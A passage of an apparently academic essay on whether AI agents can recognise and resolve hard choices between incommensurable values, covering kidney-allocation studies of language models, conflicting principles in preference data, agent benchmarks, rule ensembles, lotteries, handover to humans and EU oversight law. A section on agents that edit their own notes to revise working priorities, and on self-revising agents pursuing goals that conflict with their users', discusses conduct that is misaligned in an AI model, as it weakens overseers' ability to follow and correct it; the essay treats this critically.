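The *unreliability problem* is that training data can record what someone chose without showing whether the choice was hard. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it. The booking is the same in all three cases. Wang doubts that adding a survey answer for incommensurability would help, because most people can't reliably distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty, and the few experts who can wouldn't be representative.

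This standard is stricter than some purposes require. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a plain "undecided" button was enough for learning people's weights. Wang's worry is more serious for a developer who wants to train a system to label hard choices, because the labels would have to be correct.

Wang thinks it would be a double standard to hold this defect against AI alone, because ordinary software has it too. The defect is sometimes useful, since a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. It is most worth fixing in agents that decide more slowly and less often.

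### Nine models and one kidney

Wang's argument applies most directly to systems that optimise a score, such as a car's path planner. A language model can output "I can't decide", and researchers can test whether it does so at the right moments.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 a series of 14 choices from McElfresh and colleagues' research. Each choice was between two patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependents, and each model went through the series 60 times. People departed from the majority's choice in 17.31 percent of their answers. The eight models with reported rates departed from their own usual choices less often, from 0.24 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

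This gap is weak evidence about hard choices. The human figure comes from many people who disagree with one another, and a person can disagree with the majority without finding the choice hard. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison is relevant because a hospital would put all its questions to one model. That is a good reason to worry that relying on one model will hide disagreement among people, but it doesn't show whether the model can recognise a hard choice.

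Offering a coin flip is a more direct test. When people in McElfresh and colleagues' survey could answer "flip a coin", they chose it about 30 percent of the time. Every model chose it much less often, and most hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it the most among the models. Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models rarely chose any of these.

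Two of their robustness checks help to explain what the coin answers mean:

- *Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the highest setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin, but much of their output was gibberish. Four other models, including Llama 3.3 70B, never chose it at either the highest or the lowest setting.
- When the models couldn't see their earlier answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin for two pairs of patients who differed only in drinking. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so for one such pair.

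The coin answers in the second check resemble those of people who thought that one extra drink a week shouldn't decide who gets a kidney. They don't look like responses to a conflict between values, because only one attribute differed.

When attributes did conflict, several models behaved as if they had a strict priority order, which settles every choice unless the options tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always favoured the lighter drinker. Both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, regardless of drinking and health. People usually put age first too, but they would choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

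### What fine-tuning changed

Dickerson and colleagues then *fine-tuned* four smaller open models, training them further on a small set of examples from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs. The models trained on 30 of each person's answers and predicted the other ten. When the coin was available, the accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, rose from 45 to 66 percent, about the same as that of a simple decision tree.

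Afterwards the four often chose the coin, which none of them had chosen before. But in more than 60 percent of the cases where they chose it, the person had picked a patient, and they failed to choose it in more than 75 percent of the cases where people did.

These figures look worse than they are. Suppose that for each pair, 30 percent of people choose the coin, and that a model learns this rate perfectly and chooses the coin equally often. About 70 percent of its coin answers will still be for pairs where the person picked a patient, and it will miss about 70 percent of people's coin answers, because the patients' descriptions don't reveal who is answering. So the fine-tuned models may have learned roughly how often people are undecided but little about when they are.

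Part of the difficulty is that indecision varies from person to person. Dickerson and colleagues fitted small conventional models to 20 of each person's answers. These models predicted the person's other 20 answers, including any choices of the coin option, with 71 to 76 percent accuracy. Large language models given the same 20 answers in their prompts were 43 to 54 percent accurate. The answers evidently contained information about each person's habits that the language models did not use.

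### Newer models and more coins

Models from 2026 can appear undecided where people usually favor one option. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 newer models in 19 configurations, some with extended reasoning. The choice was whether to give a kidney to a patient who had never harmed their own health or to one who had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs but had since stopped. People chose the first patient 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 percent for models with extended reasoning and 24.7 percent for the others. Most configurations opted to decide at random in nearly every trial.

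Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the scenario. The patients were otherwise identical, the behaviour had the same medical effects for both, and the models wouldn't act on the one remaining difference. The wording of the random option made no difference. The models were also newer, so the scenario may not fully explain the contrast.

Choosing at random here doesn't show that the models recognised a hard choice, because they had reached a definite conclusion that the two patients have equal claims. They held the second patient responsible for the behaviour about as much as people did, but they rated it more unfair to decide on that basis, at 5.6 on a 7-point scale against 3.9 for people. In their written reasoning, they usually acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness.

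If the claims really are equal, a small additional reason should break the tie. A version about hip replacements comes close to testing this, because smoking didn't cause the disease but did make recovery from surgery harder. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning chose at random every time for kidneys and lung cancer treatment, but gave the hip replacement to the non-smoker in 85 percent of trials, as expected if the claims were tied. Most models still chose at random, though, and the average change wasn't statistically significant.

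*Act or Escalate?* (2026) let models escalate a decision instead of making it, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should hit. The models escalated between 68 and 100 percent of the time, which the paper interprets as appropriate uncertainty. But escalating almost every dilemma isn't evidence that a model can tell which ones are hard. Llama 3.3 70B, which hardly ever chose to flip a coin when allocating kidneys, escalated at least 97 percent of these dilemmas. How undecided a model seems depends heavily on the scenario and on which way of avoiding the choice the researchers offer.

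### When principles conflict

Developers often train chatbots to follow written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examine what happens when the principles don't settle which of two answers is better. They call the annotator's freedom to decide *alignment discretion*, by analogy with the discretion of judges, and sort pairs of answers into three groups:

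- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- *Conflict*: two principles favour different answers. If a user feels ill, "take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "see a doctor" does better at referring people to experts.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer.

Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public datasets of human preferences, using GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favoured. They found conflict in 15 to 20 percent of pairs.

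Principles can conflict without making a choice hard. Wang notes that Buyl and colleagues' definition is essentially Pareto efficiency. If a user asks how to poison a neighbour, a full answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so the principles conflict, but nobody should find the choice hard. The share of hard choices in these datasets is therefore probably well below 15 percent, unless the 21 principles leave out something important.

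The human annotators also went against a consensus surprisingly often, in 28.9 percent of such cases in Anthropic's dataset and 14 to 20 percent in Peking University's. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes it instead as misreading or ignoring the principles. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what the principles favoured. It departed from the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, but only because it was being compared with its own judgments.

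Each preference in such a dataset may therefore record an easy choice, a hard one or a mistake, and the dataset doesn't label which. Models can still learn a rough ranking of the principles from training. Reward models trained directly on the Anthropic data ordered 14 to 21 percent of pairs of principles differently from the annotators. Among off-the-shelf chatbots, GPT-4o differed on 35 percent of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 53 percent, while a random ordering would differ on 50 percent on average. But even a perfect copy of the annotators' ranking wouldn't show when two principles are too evenly matched for a ranking to settle the choice.

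### Benchmarks for agents that act

Tests of agents, which take actions instead of answering questions, mostly don't measure whether the agent can tell that a choice is hard. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on 98 simulated trolley problems using a *morality chain*, a list of norms in a fixed order of priority. The weights make the order strict. With two norms, the higher one has a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1, so a 1 percent improvement on the higher norm counts for more than full compliance with the lower one.

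In one of their scenarios, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley so that it kills three, or push a bystander into its path, which kills only the bystander. One norm forbids harming someone personally and the other says to minimise deaths. The formula of Rosen and colleagues gives these scores, out of 1:

| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm comes first | Score if minimising deaths comes first |
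|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the ranking changes the best action from diverting the trolley to pushing the bystander. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent follows a ranking it has been given, but it can't test whether the agent recognises that the ranking is contestable. An agent that stopped to ask would get the same score as one that did nothing.

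*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. Each task contains an unstated conflict between two values, and the benchmark treats neither as the correct choice. Psychologists checked two example solutions for every task, one for each value, and another language model scores how far the agent's actions served each value. The 14 models tested had very similar priorities. On an inventory of values in everyday life, for instance, privacy ranked in the bottom two for every model.

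Dong and colleagues get these priorities by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which ranks the values in a single order. An agent that consistently gives two values equal attention and one that swings between them could end up with the same ranking. The separate scores for each value would distinguish these agents, so it would be better to report those too. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) lets a model's priorities vary with the context, which is more realistic than one fixed order. But it still defines each priority by what the model does "when forced to decide", so it can't represent a pair of values that the model is unable to rank.

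### Whether a verdict is a choice

Wang doubts all this evidence on more basic grounds, arguing that a language model role-plays a decision-maker by predicting text, even when software turns the text into actions. On this view, a model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona won't visit either city and has no objective of eating seafood or saving money, and no one can tell from its internal workings whether it weighs anything. Wang therefore uses cars and organ allocation as the main examples.

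The point about seafood would also rule out a formula that allocates livers, which doesn't want anyone to live but which Wang counts as making decisions. Wang's better reason is that the formula compares the actual candidates on stated objectives, while nobody knows what a language model compares. But this uncertainty also weakens the claim that all current agents face the Identification Problem. Wang accepts that the proof from optimisation doesn't apply to language models, so for them the claim rests on the lack of any study showing that they recognise a hard choice. That lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt that they can, but it doesn't prove that they can't.

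Whether the output is really a choice also matters less once the agent has bought the ticket. The user spends the night in the airport either way, and somebody should be able to say whether the trade-off was close. But different evidence counts when an agent acts. Dong and colleagues gave models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and the models' priorities differed greatly between the two. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found a related shift in ten models, which tended to give broad social values less priority and practical or personal ones more when they moved from rating abstract statements to resolving concrete conflicts. An agent's answers to a questionnaire are therefore a poor guide to how it will trade off values when it acts, and probably also to whether it will stop when it should.

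### Rules that must agree

Wang sketches a remedy that borrows the idea that several rankings of the options can be permissible at once. The agent has a set of scoring rules with slightly different weights instead of a single rule. Engineers call such a set an *ensemble* and ordinarily take a vote among its members to get the most accurate answer, but Wang's version requires unanimity. If every rule favours the same option, the agent prefers it. If every rule gives a tie, the agent is indifferent. If the rules disagree, the agent reports a hard choice.

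Suppose option A scores 8 on the first value and 3 on the second, while B scores 4 and 6. The first value has a weight of w and the second has 1 − w, so

A = 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

B = 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w.

A and B score the same when 7w = 3, or w ≈ 0.43. If the designer accepts any weight from 0.35 to 0.55, B scores higher under the rules with weights below 0.43 and A scores higher under those with weights above it. The table shows what happens as A improves. Each score changes at a constant rate with the weight, so if the same option scores higher at both ends of the range, it also scores higher at every weight in between.

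| Option | Score at w = 0.35 | Score at w = 0.55 | Result against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (4, 6) | 5.30 | 4.90 | – |
| A (8, 3) | 4.75 | 5.75 | The rules disagree |
| A improved to (8.3, 3) | 4.86 | 5.92 | The rules disagree |
| A improved to (10, 3) | 5.45 | 6.85 | A is better |

Every rule in the ensemble ranks the improved A above the original, but the small improvement doesn't settle the choice between A and B. The ensemble therefore reproduces the small-improvement test, which no single rule can do. The large improvement does settle the choice, as it should. The ensemble also handles the Holocaust and the cake correctly, since no reasonable weight favours the cake.

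The ensemble does less well with ties. Two rules with different weights can't both give a tie between A and B unless the options have the same score on each value. The ensemble would therefore report a hard choice for the shopper who is exactly indifferent between two different bundles of fruit. It also doesn't distinguish Sartre's student from someone choosing a holiday, because the rules can disagree about either choice. A designer could add a measure of what is at stake, such as the most by which any rule scores the chosen option below the alternative. In the example, this is 0.55 points for choosing A and 0.85 for choosing B.

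### Who sets the range?

The range determines which choices count as hard. If the designer accepts only weights from 0.45 to 0.55, every rule favours A and the original choice is easy. If the range starts at 0.25 instead of 0.35, even A with (10, 3) is not ahead at every weight, because B is ahead below 0.33. An agent will report hard choices constantly if its range is wide and hardly ever if it is very narrow.

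Wang doesn't say who should set the range, and people will disagree about its limits for the same reasons they disagree about weights. If the range allowed any weight on distance from 10 to 15 percent, the ensemble would flag the choice between the two invented lung candidates whose order reversed at 11.3 percent. Somebody who thought 10 percent was already too high would call that choice easy. A hospital that wanted fewer interruptions might also narrow the range, and its records would then no longer show some choices as hard even though they still were.

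The ensemble also can't tell a hard choice from uncertainty about the weights. Wang contrasts the ensemble with *robust optimisation*, a method for making decisions that hold up when some quantities are unknown. Robust optimisation treats the weights as a continuous range that contains an unknown correct value, whereas Wang uses separate, precise rules and assumes that none of them is uniquely correct. In the example, the two approaches differ in what the designer believes about the weights but give the same output, because two rules at 0.35 and 0.55 disagree exactly when the weights in the continuous range between them do.

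Whether a correct weight exists affects what the agent should do next. Suppose one does, and it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55. Then A has about a 61 percent chance of being better, and at the average weight of 0.45 it leads 5.25 to 5.10. The agent has reason to choose A and to look for evidence about the correct weight. If there is no correct weight, the 61 percent isn't the probability of anything, and there is no evidence about the weight to find.

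Designers would have to tell the agent which situation it is in, and they could do this by separating two kinds of disagreement. Suppose they are sure that weights from 0.45 to 0.55 are all acceptable but unsure about weights down to 0.35. The agent can then report that A is better on the narrow range and that the choice is hard on the wide one, so more thought about the range might settle it. If the rules give different answers even within the narrow range, refining its limits won't help. This approach takes more effort than a single set of rules, and it still depends on people judging correctly which doubts they could resolve. Wang offers the ensemble only as a concept and hasn't tested whether it is feasible. It would also be slower and need more computation than a single score, so it suits an agent that books a few flights a month better than a car that compares paths many times a second.

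## What a system can do when no option is best

An agent that recognises a hard choice still has to make it. If it is choosing between two flights for its user, the last seat may sell while it waits. The agent could pick either flight, draw lots, ask a person, or perhaps commit to one of the values at stake.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a system can't act in such cases without giving up something important. A designer can keep the values separate and have the system list the Pareto-efficient options, but the system must eventually select one. According to Spizzirri, it can do so only by

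- applying an implicit weighting, which brings back the exchange rate the designer wanted to avoid
- breaking the tie arbitrarily, which abandons the claim to be aligned with human values
- deferring to a person on each decision, which doesn't scale.

The claim about weighting is too strong. No weighted sum selects the museum's compromise policy (section 3), so a director who picks it can't have been adding up weighted scores. Even when some set of weights would lead to the same choice, making that choice doesn't mean the director endorses those weights.

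Arbitrariness is a problem only if alignment requires a unique answer. Suppose everyone who knows the facts and shares the user's values would accept a trip to either Lisbon or Barcelona. They would not object if an agent arbitrarily booked Lisbon. Spizzirri's complaint about arbitrariness does apply to a system that picks at random from the whole Pareto-efficient set, since that set can include a piece of cake as one option and preventing the Holocaust as another.

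Spizzirri adds that deferring to people faces the *is-ought gap*, David Hume's point that facts alone never entail what anyone ought to do, because a person's answer is just another fact about what someone said. The objection is fair if the system treats the answer as evidence of what is right. But a user who chooses Lisbon is exercising authority over their own holiday, and the agent only needs the premise that it should respect that authority. The objection about scale is much stronger, and it limits what designers can hand over.

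Spizzirri attributes the difficulty to "closure", the point at which a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs. But revising a system's values more often wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the system would still have to select an option each time it acted, just as Sartre's student does. If all three ways of acting were unacceptable, people couldn't make hard choices acceptably either.

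### Picking an option that nothing beats

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in a 1977 article. A shopper who wants a tin of soup and is indifferent between several identical ones has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take any particular one, and just picks.

The tins are equally good, so this isn't yet a hard choice. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes Raz's broader view, which he called the "basic belief". Raz thought that reason usually permits any of several options without requiring a particular one, and that the options needn't be equally good. Law and the clarinet can both be reasonable careers even if a raise in one wouldn't settle the choice, as it would if they were equally good.

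Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a robot could treat every option in a hard choice as good enough and flip a coin. They think this idea deserves a closer look, but note that the robot must first be able to recognise hard choices.

The robot must also discard the bad options. Philosophers often say that any *undominated* option is permissible, but "undominated" can mean either that an option is Pareto-efficient or that no alternative is better overall. Only the second meaning makes picking safe, because the cake is a bad option and is still Pareto-efficient.

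The agent should also consider doing nothing. If the user would rather stay at home than spend a night in an airport, the agent shouldn't pick the cheap flight with the overnight layover just because it can't rank that flight against the expensive one.

An arbitrary pick can also give someone an unearned advantage. If an agent always takes the first suitable flight in its search results, airlines will have a reason to pay for first place. The agent's later choices also have to fit the pick. If it picks Lisbon over Barcelona when booking a flight, then chooses between them again when booking a hotel, its user could end up with a flight to Lisbon and a room in Barcelona. The agent can avoid this by recording the pick and reconsidering it only when something relevant changes.

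Kozlovski gives an example of how awkward it can be to explain a choice. A meal-planning system recommends a banana "because of the creaminess", and the user asks whether creaminess is better than the sweetness of a pear. The system replies that it isn't, and that it picked the banana for being creamy, although the pear was also a good choice. The user is baffled because the explanation shows why a banana is acceptable but not why the system preferred it to the pear.

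The system would do better to say that both fruits were good and that it picked one. Few people would mind that answer about dessert, but a loan applicant might mind it a great deal. The applicant would at least learn from an honest answer that the lender could reasonably have decided the other way.

### Drawing lots

A lottery selects an option at random, so nobody can influence the selection through the order of the search results. It requires almost no resources, and a designer can test whether the draw is fair.

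If an agent chooses at random, someone has to decide which options go into the draw. Suppose two flights to Lisbon leave ten minutes apart and one flight goes to Barcelona. A draw among the three flights gives Lisbon a two-thirds chance because it has more flights. If the hard choice is between the cities, the agent should pick a city at random and then choose a flight there.

Lots have another advantage when several people have a claim to something that only one can have. If two patients are on a par for a single liver, a draw gives each a half chance, and nobody has to declare that one matters less. But the doctors must first rule out that one patient has a stronger claim. A draw between a dying patient and a stable one would usually be a serious mistake. (Whether lotteries should also settle a long series of cases is a separate matter.)

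Apart from the problems described in section 2, Chang's rule against tossing a coin between options on a par leaves aside outside considerations. These often give an autonomous system a reason to toss a coin. For example, the fare may expire in ten minutes, or the user may have asked not to be disturbed. So Chang can allow many of the coin tosses a designer would want.

Wang rejects Chang's rule for minor choices. Picking arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona seems entirely appropriate, whereas a coin toss often seems unfitting in a choice like the one Sartre's student faced. This is more plausible than treating both cases alike. A traveller can enjoy either city without having had a reason to prefer it. The student may spend years caring for his mother or fighting in the war, and if he only tossed a coin, he will have little reason to give himself when he wonders why he isn't doing the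 other.

Wang argues that randomising may also reduce an agent's accountability, because it breaks the causal link between the agent's internal state and the option it takes. The people who set up the lottery are still accountable for using one and for the options it includes.

### How a commitment creates a reason

Chang thinks that people can do something better than picking. Goodman explains the theory by distinguishing *given reasons*, which depend on facts outside the person's will, from *will-based reasons*, which a person creates by committing to something. In Raz's case, it works like this:

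1. The given reasons include the lawyer's income and the pleasure of playing music. After weighing them all, the chooser finds the careers on a par.
2. The chooser commits to a feature of one career, such as a life spent making music.
3. The commitment is itself a new reason to become a clarinettist.
4. Counting that reason, the chooser now has most reason to choose the clarinet.

Promises show that people can create reasons by their own acts. If you promise to meet a friend at noon, the promise gives you a new reason to be there. Chang's claim is more ambitious, because on her account the chooser gains a reason just by committing to an option, without promising anyone anything.

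Chang limits will-based reasons to cases where the given reasons don't settle the choice, so people can't justify a terrible career just by committing to it. Laitinen and Sahlgren find this limit odd, since people can promise to do things they already had enough reason to do, or enough reason not to do.

It is also unclear what makes a commitment better than a coin toss. If the chooser has no more reason to commit to music than to law, the commitment seems just as arbitrary. Its advantage probably comes later. A musician who has committed to the clarinet has a reason to keep practising and to turn down a decent office job, while one who tossed a coin may still have no more reason to play than to take the job.

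Goodman warns against drifting when the stakes are high and cites Hannah Arendt on people who went along with the Nazis without conviction. The example doesn't support the point well, because going along with the Nazis wasn't on a par with refusing, and a sincere commitment to them would have been no better.

### Commitments as changes in weights

An agent could imitate part of this. In the ensemble from section 7, option A scores 8 on the first value and 3 on the second, B scores 4 and 6, and the agent accepts any weight on the first value from 0.35 to 0.55. Some of these weights favor A and others favor B, so the choice is hard. "Committing" to the first value could mean dropping the lower weights, or it could mean giving that value extra weight. The two approaches give different results once B improves substantially, to 5.6 and 6.

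| Weights the agent accepts | A against B | A against the improved B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.55, before any commitment | Hard | The improved B is better |
| 0.45 to 0.55, after dropping the lower weights | A is better | The improved B is better |
| 0.45 to 0.65, after adding extra weight | A is better | Hard |

Laitinen and Sahlgren object that commitments create new hard choices while settling old ones. The table shows that adding weight can make an easy choice hard, as it does for the improved B. Dropping weights never can, because rules that all agreed before will still agree when there are fewer of them. Chang's commitments add a reason, which seems closer to adding weight, so the objection applies to them.

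It isn't necessarily a defect if options become harder to compare. Someone who has committed to music should find a generous offer from a law firm harder to weigh than before. But a designer who only wants the agent to be consistent has good reason to drop weights instead of adding them. Whether adding or dropping weights amounts to a commitment is a separate question.

### Whether a machine can commit

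Goodman concludes that hard choices set a "hard limit" on AI. He argues partly that an objective function can't express parity. But a system can keep several utility functions, as section 3 explained. He also argues that when reasons run out, someone has to create new ones, and that only people can do this. He therefore rejects the hope that solving intelligence would let AI solve everything else.

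The better part of Goodman's argument is about learning from behaviour. If a person forms a preference only by choosing, a machine can't learn it from their earlier behaviour, because it doesn't exist yet. No amount of data about a user's past holidays would reveal a commitment they haven't made.

Laitinen and Sahlgren add that robots lack *normative powers*, the authority to create reasons and duties by deciding something. A meeting can adopt a binding policy and an adult can make a contract, but a robot that turns left doesn't thereby give anyone a reason to respect its decision. They also doubt that people could commit on the robot's behalf in advance:

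- Designers could program a delivery robot always to prefer one kind of option. The robot then wouldn't recognise the choice as hard, and the designers may have no authority to settle it. Someone who builds a voting machine can rig the result, but that isn't the same as casting the citizens' votes.
- Users do have authority over many of their own choices and could record their values in the settings. But the recorded values may still conflict in a new case. The robot could stop and phone the user, which would make it less autonomous.

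The objection to designers is persuasive, but the one to users is weaker. People often authorise others to settle details for them. You can tell a travel agent to book whichever decent hotel they like, and you're then bound by the booking. An AI agent could act under similar permission. It wouldn't have committed in Chang's sense, but the user would have agreed in advance to accept the result.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) makes a more sweeping argument against language models trained with human feedback. Training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and other values into a single reward, so according to Sarma, such a system can't treat a norm as something it must never trade away, or stop because continuing would be impermissible. Sarma calls the ability to hold such boundaries "incommensurability", which is a different use of the word, since a boundary that rules out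 an option makes the choice easier.

A model trained on a single number can still learn to say that neither option is better. The number can measure how well the model labels choices without ranking the options themselves, and the labels can include "hard" for choices where neither option is better. Training would then push the model towards using that label when it is correct.

Sarma also contrasts a pilot, who stops relying on contradictory instruments, with an autopilot that carries on optimising. Real autopilots often disconnect in this situation. The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected in 2009 when ice caused inconsistent airspeed readings, and the crew then lost control of the plane. Engineers can build a separate check that stops a system, though stopping is not always safe.

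### Does weighing reasons require consciousness?

David Hodgson, an Australian judge and philosopher, doubted that machines can do this for a different reason. He thought people often weigh reasons that have no common scale or rule, and can do so reasonably because conscious experience lets them grasp a whole situation at once. The legal scholar Allan McCay has used this argument to challenge the idea that unconscious algorithms could make human decision-makers redundant.

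A program can compare options on unlike values without experiencing them, as the ensemble does once someone has supplied the weights. People also weigh unlike considerations with little conscious thought, as drivers do when they pass a cyclist, though a judge deciding on a sentence does seem to consider the crime, the victim and the offender together, without adding up points.

Hodgson's argument is also weaker in hard choices, where no option is best, than in merely difficult ones. Conscious judgment might be the way to find the better of two prison sentences when no formula can identify it, but only if one of them really is better. Consciousness could still matter for committing to an option or for understanding what a prison sentence means, but a machine doesn't need it to pick one of two acceptable flights.

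*Artificial Persons* (2026) gives some support to the other side by arguing that frontier language models already show considerable *normative competence*: they can identify what matters morally in new cases and govern their behaviour by long constitutional documents. This makes it harder to claim that machines can only follow rigid rules. But applying norms isn't the same as committing to an end when the norms don't settle what to do. John Rawls distinguished a capacity for a sense of justice from a capacity to form and revise one's own idea of a good life. The paper's evidence concerns something like the first capacity, while Chang's commitments look more like the second.

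### Agents that revise their own objectives

Wang calls the remaining difficulty the *Resolution Problem*. To resolve a hard choice, an agent must go from having no preference to having one by deliberating, without learning new facts. Tossing a coin doesn't count, nor does switching off the ensemble and using a single rule. In Wang's view, Sartre's student would remake himself by resolving his choice, but no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in a similar way.

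Wang acknowledges that some systems make limited changes to their own reward models, but says that people design the procedures for doing so. Humans also revise their own values by means they didn't design, such as the habits their parents taught them. Wang replies that human self-revision usually doesn't serve the purposes of some higher authority. That is a real difference, but it concerns whom the revision serves. An employee can sincerely rethink their priorities at work even though the employer asked them to.

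The claim looks too strong in one respect, given the systems available in 2026. If a model can govern its behaviour by a long written document, as *Artificial Persons* reports, changing the document can change its priorities. Software can also let an agent edit its own notes. After a difficult booking, the agent might write "prefer arriving in time for dinner to saving $80" and follow that note next month. It would then have revised a working priority without a person choosing the new one.

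This falls short of what Wang has in mind. The user can delete the model's notes, and the training that determines how the model reads them hasn't changed. Wang would probably also say that the model is role-playing someone with a preference. So the claim that agents can't revise their objectives at all is no longer true of working priorities, but it may still be true of the deeper kind of change that Sartre's student goes through.

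There are good reasons not to want a system to change its own objectives. Wang points out that such an agent might pursue goals that conflict with ours, and that its decisions, already hard to interpret, would become harder to follow. Resolving a hard choice requires only a limited adjustment, but it may be difficult to keep it limited. People might also want to make some trade-offs themselves, even if a machine could.

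Wang suggests that if we ever hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, they'll need to be able to resolve those choices. This is a weak reason to build agents with that ability now. The people who deploy an AI travel agent can already be accountable for it, and a user who gets an acceptable flight gains little from knowing that the agent worked out its own identity while choosing it.

The dinner note is a small example of the danger. It could be a sensible way to stay consistent, or it could lead the agent to start favoring expensive flights when the user doesn't. An agent that proposes the note and lets the user approve it can stay consistent with much less risk.

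### Handing the case to a person

Chang proposes that machines recognise hard choices, stop, and wait for human input. The person could then commit to an option, which Chang thinks the machine can't do. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a publicly funded project in which Chang is developing this approach to design.

*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) gives a more general reason for involving people. Truths about the world fit together, so a language model may be able to use some of them to fill gaps and correct mistakes in others. For example, it can use the locations of Lisbon and Barcelona to work out which is further west. Queloz argues that values don't fit together so neatly, because they are plural, conflicting and incommensurable. A model can't work out what someone ought to do this year just from the fact that they put family before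 work last year. Queloz concludes that human agency must play a greater part in practical decisions.

This is a good reason to distrust a model that extrapolates a person's values from their past choices. But it doesn't show that a person must make every decision that involves values. If both flights are acceptable, the user loses little when the agent picks one.

Queloz also stresses that practical deliberation is personal. In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, Muriel Leuenberger uses this point to argue against advisers tailored to one individual, and Queloz responds in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*. The same worry applies when an agent hands a decision back to its user. If the agent adds "you usually choose the cheaper one," many users will just agree with the prediction instead of making the choice themselves.

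### Human control when reasons run out

Philosophers developed the idea of *meaningful human control* in the debate over autonomous weapons. The version Kozlovski examines has two conditions. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. *Tracing* requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their responsibility for it.

A system has difficulty tracking human reasons when those reasons don't favour any one option. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio suggest ranking reasons by how directly they influence the system's behaviour. In their example, Lucy takes manual control of her self-driving car but fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes over again because her immediate wish to drive conflicts with safety, a more distant reason.

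This works for Lucy because safety so clearly matters more. Kozlovski contrasts Lucy's case with that of an officer whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. The officer could negotiate with the soldiers or punish them, and has to consider justice, deterrence and reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd for a designer to give each reason a number and calculate the "best" response, because several responses may be valid and no calculation can show that one is best.

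Tracing has a related problem. Suppose a system recommends patient A for an organ, when it could as reasonably have recommended patient B. Citing A's age doesn't explain the recommendation, since other factors favoured B. Kozlovski notes that the doctor may also be reluctant to contest the recommendation because it is reasonable. The doctor then has formal control but decides very little.

A better handover would show both patients and what favours each, without a recommendation. The doctor would then know there was a choice to make. This takes more of the doctor's time, and Kozlovski warns that if such cases are common, a system that gives no recommendation in them could become much less useful.

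People don't always benefit from having to decide. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it can be good for autonomous machines to sometimes leave nobody responsible. The participant who said they wouldn't sleep well after choosing between two kidney patients might agree. A lottery would spare them the choice, but patients could still ask who decided to use it. Danaher's argument is therefore a stronger reason to relieve the individual doctor than to excuse the hospital.

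### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns human oversight of systems that the act classes as high-risk, including many that people use in hiring, credit scoring, emergency triage and the courts. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits
- stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
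- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to make each decision. It also doesn't directly govern two of the three fields in section 6, because the act excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle law.

As passed in 2024, the act set its obligations to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

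Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, people can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

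In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who nearly always follows the score.

Neither article depends on whether a choice is hard. A borrower the bank was clearly right to refuse may be entitled to human intervention, while a traveller whose agent made a hard choice between two flights probably isn't. That's sensible, because a loan usually matters more than a flight. But following the law won't ensure that people see the hard cases. A reviewer who receives one also needs to know that the facts may not settle it.

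### How many cases people can take

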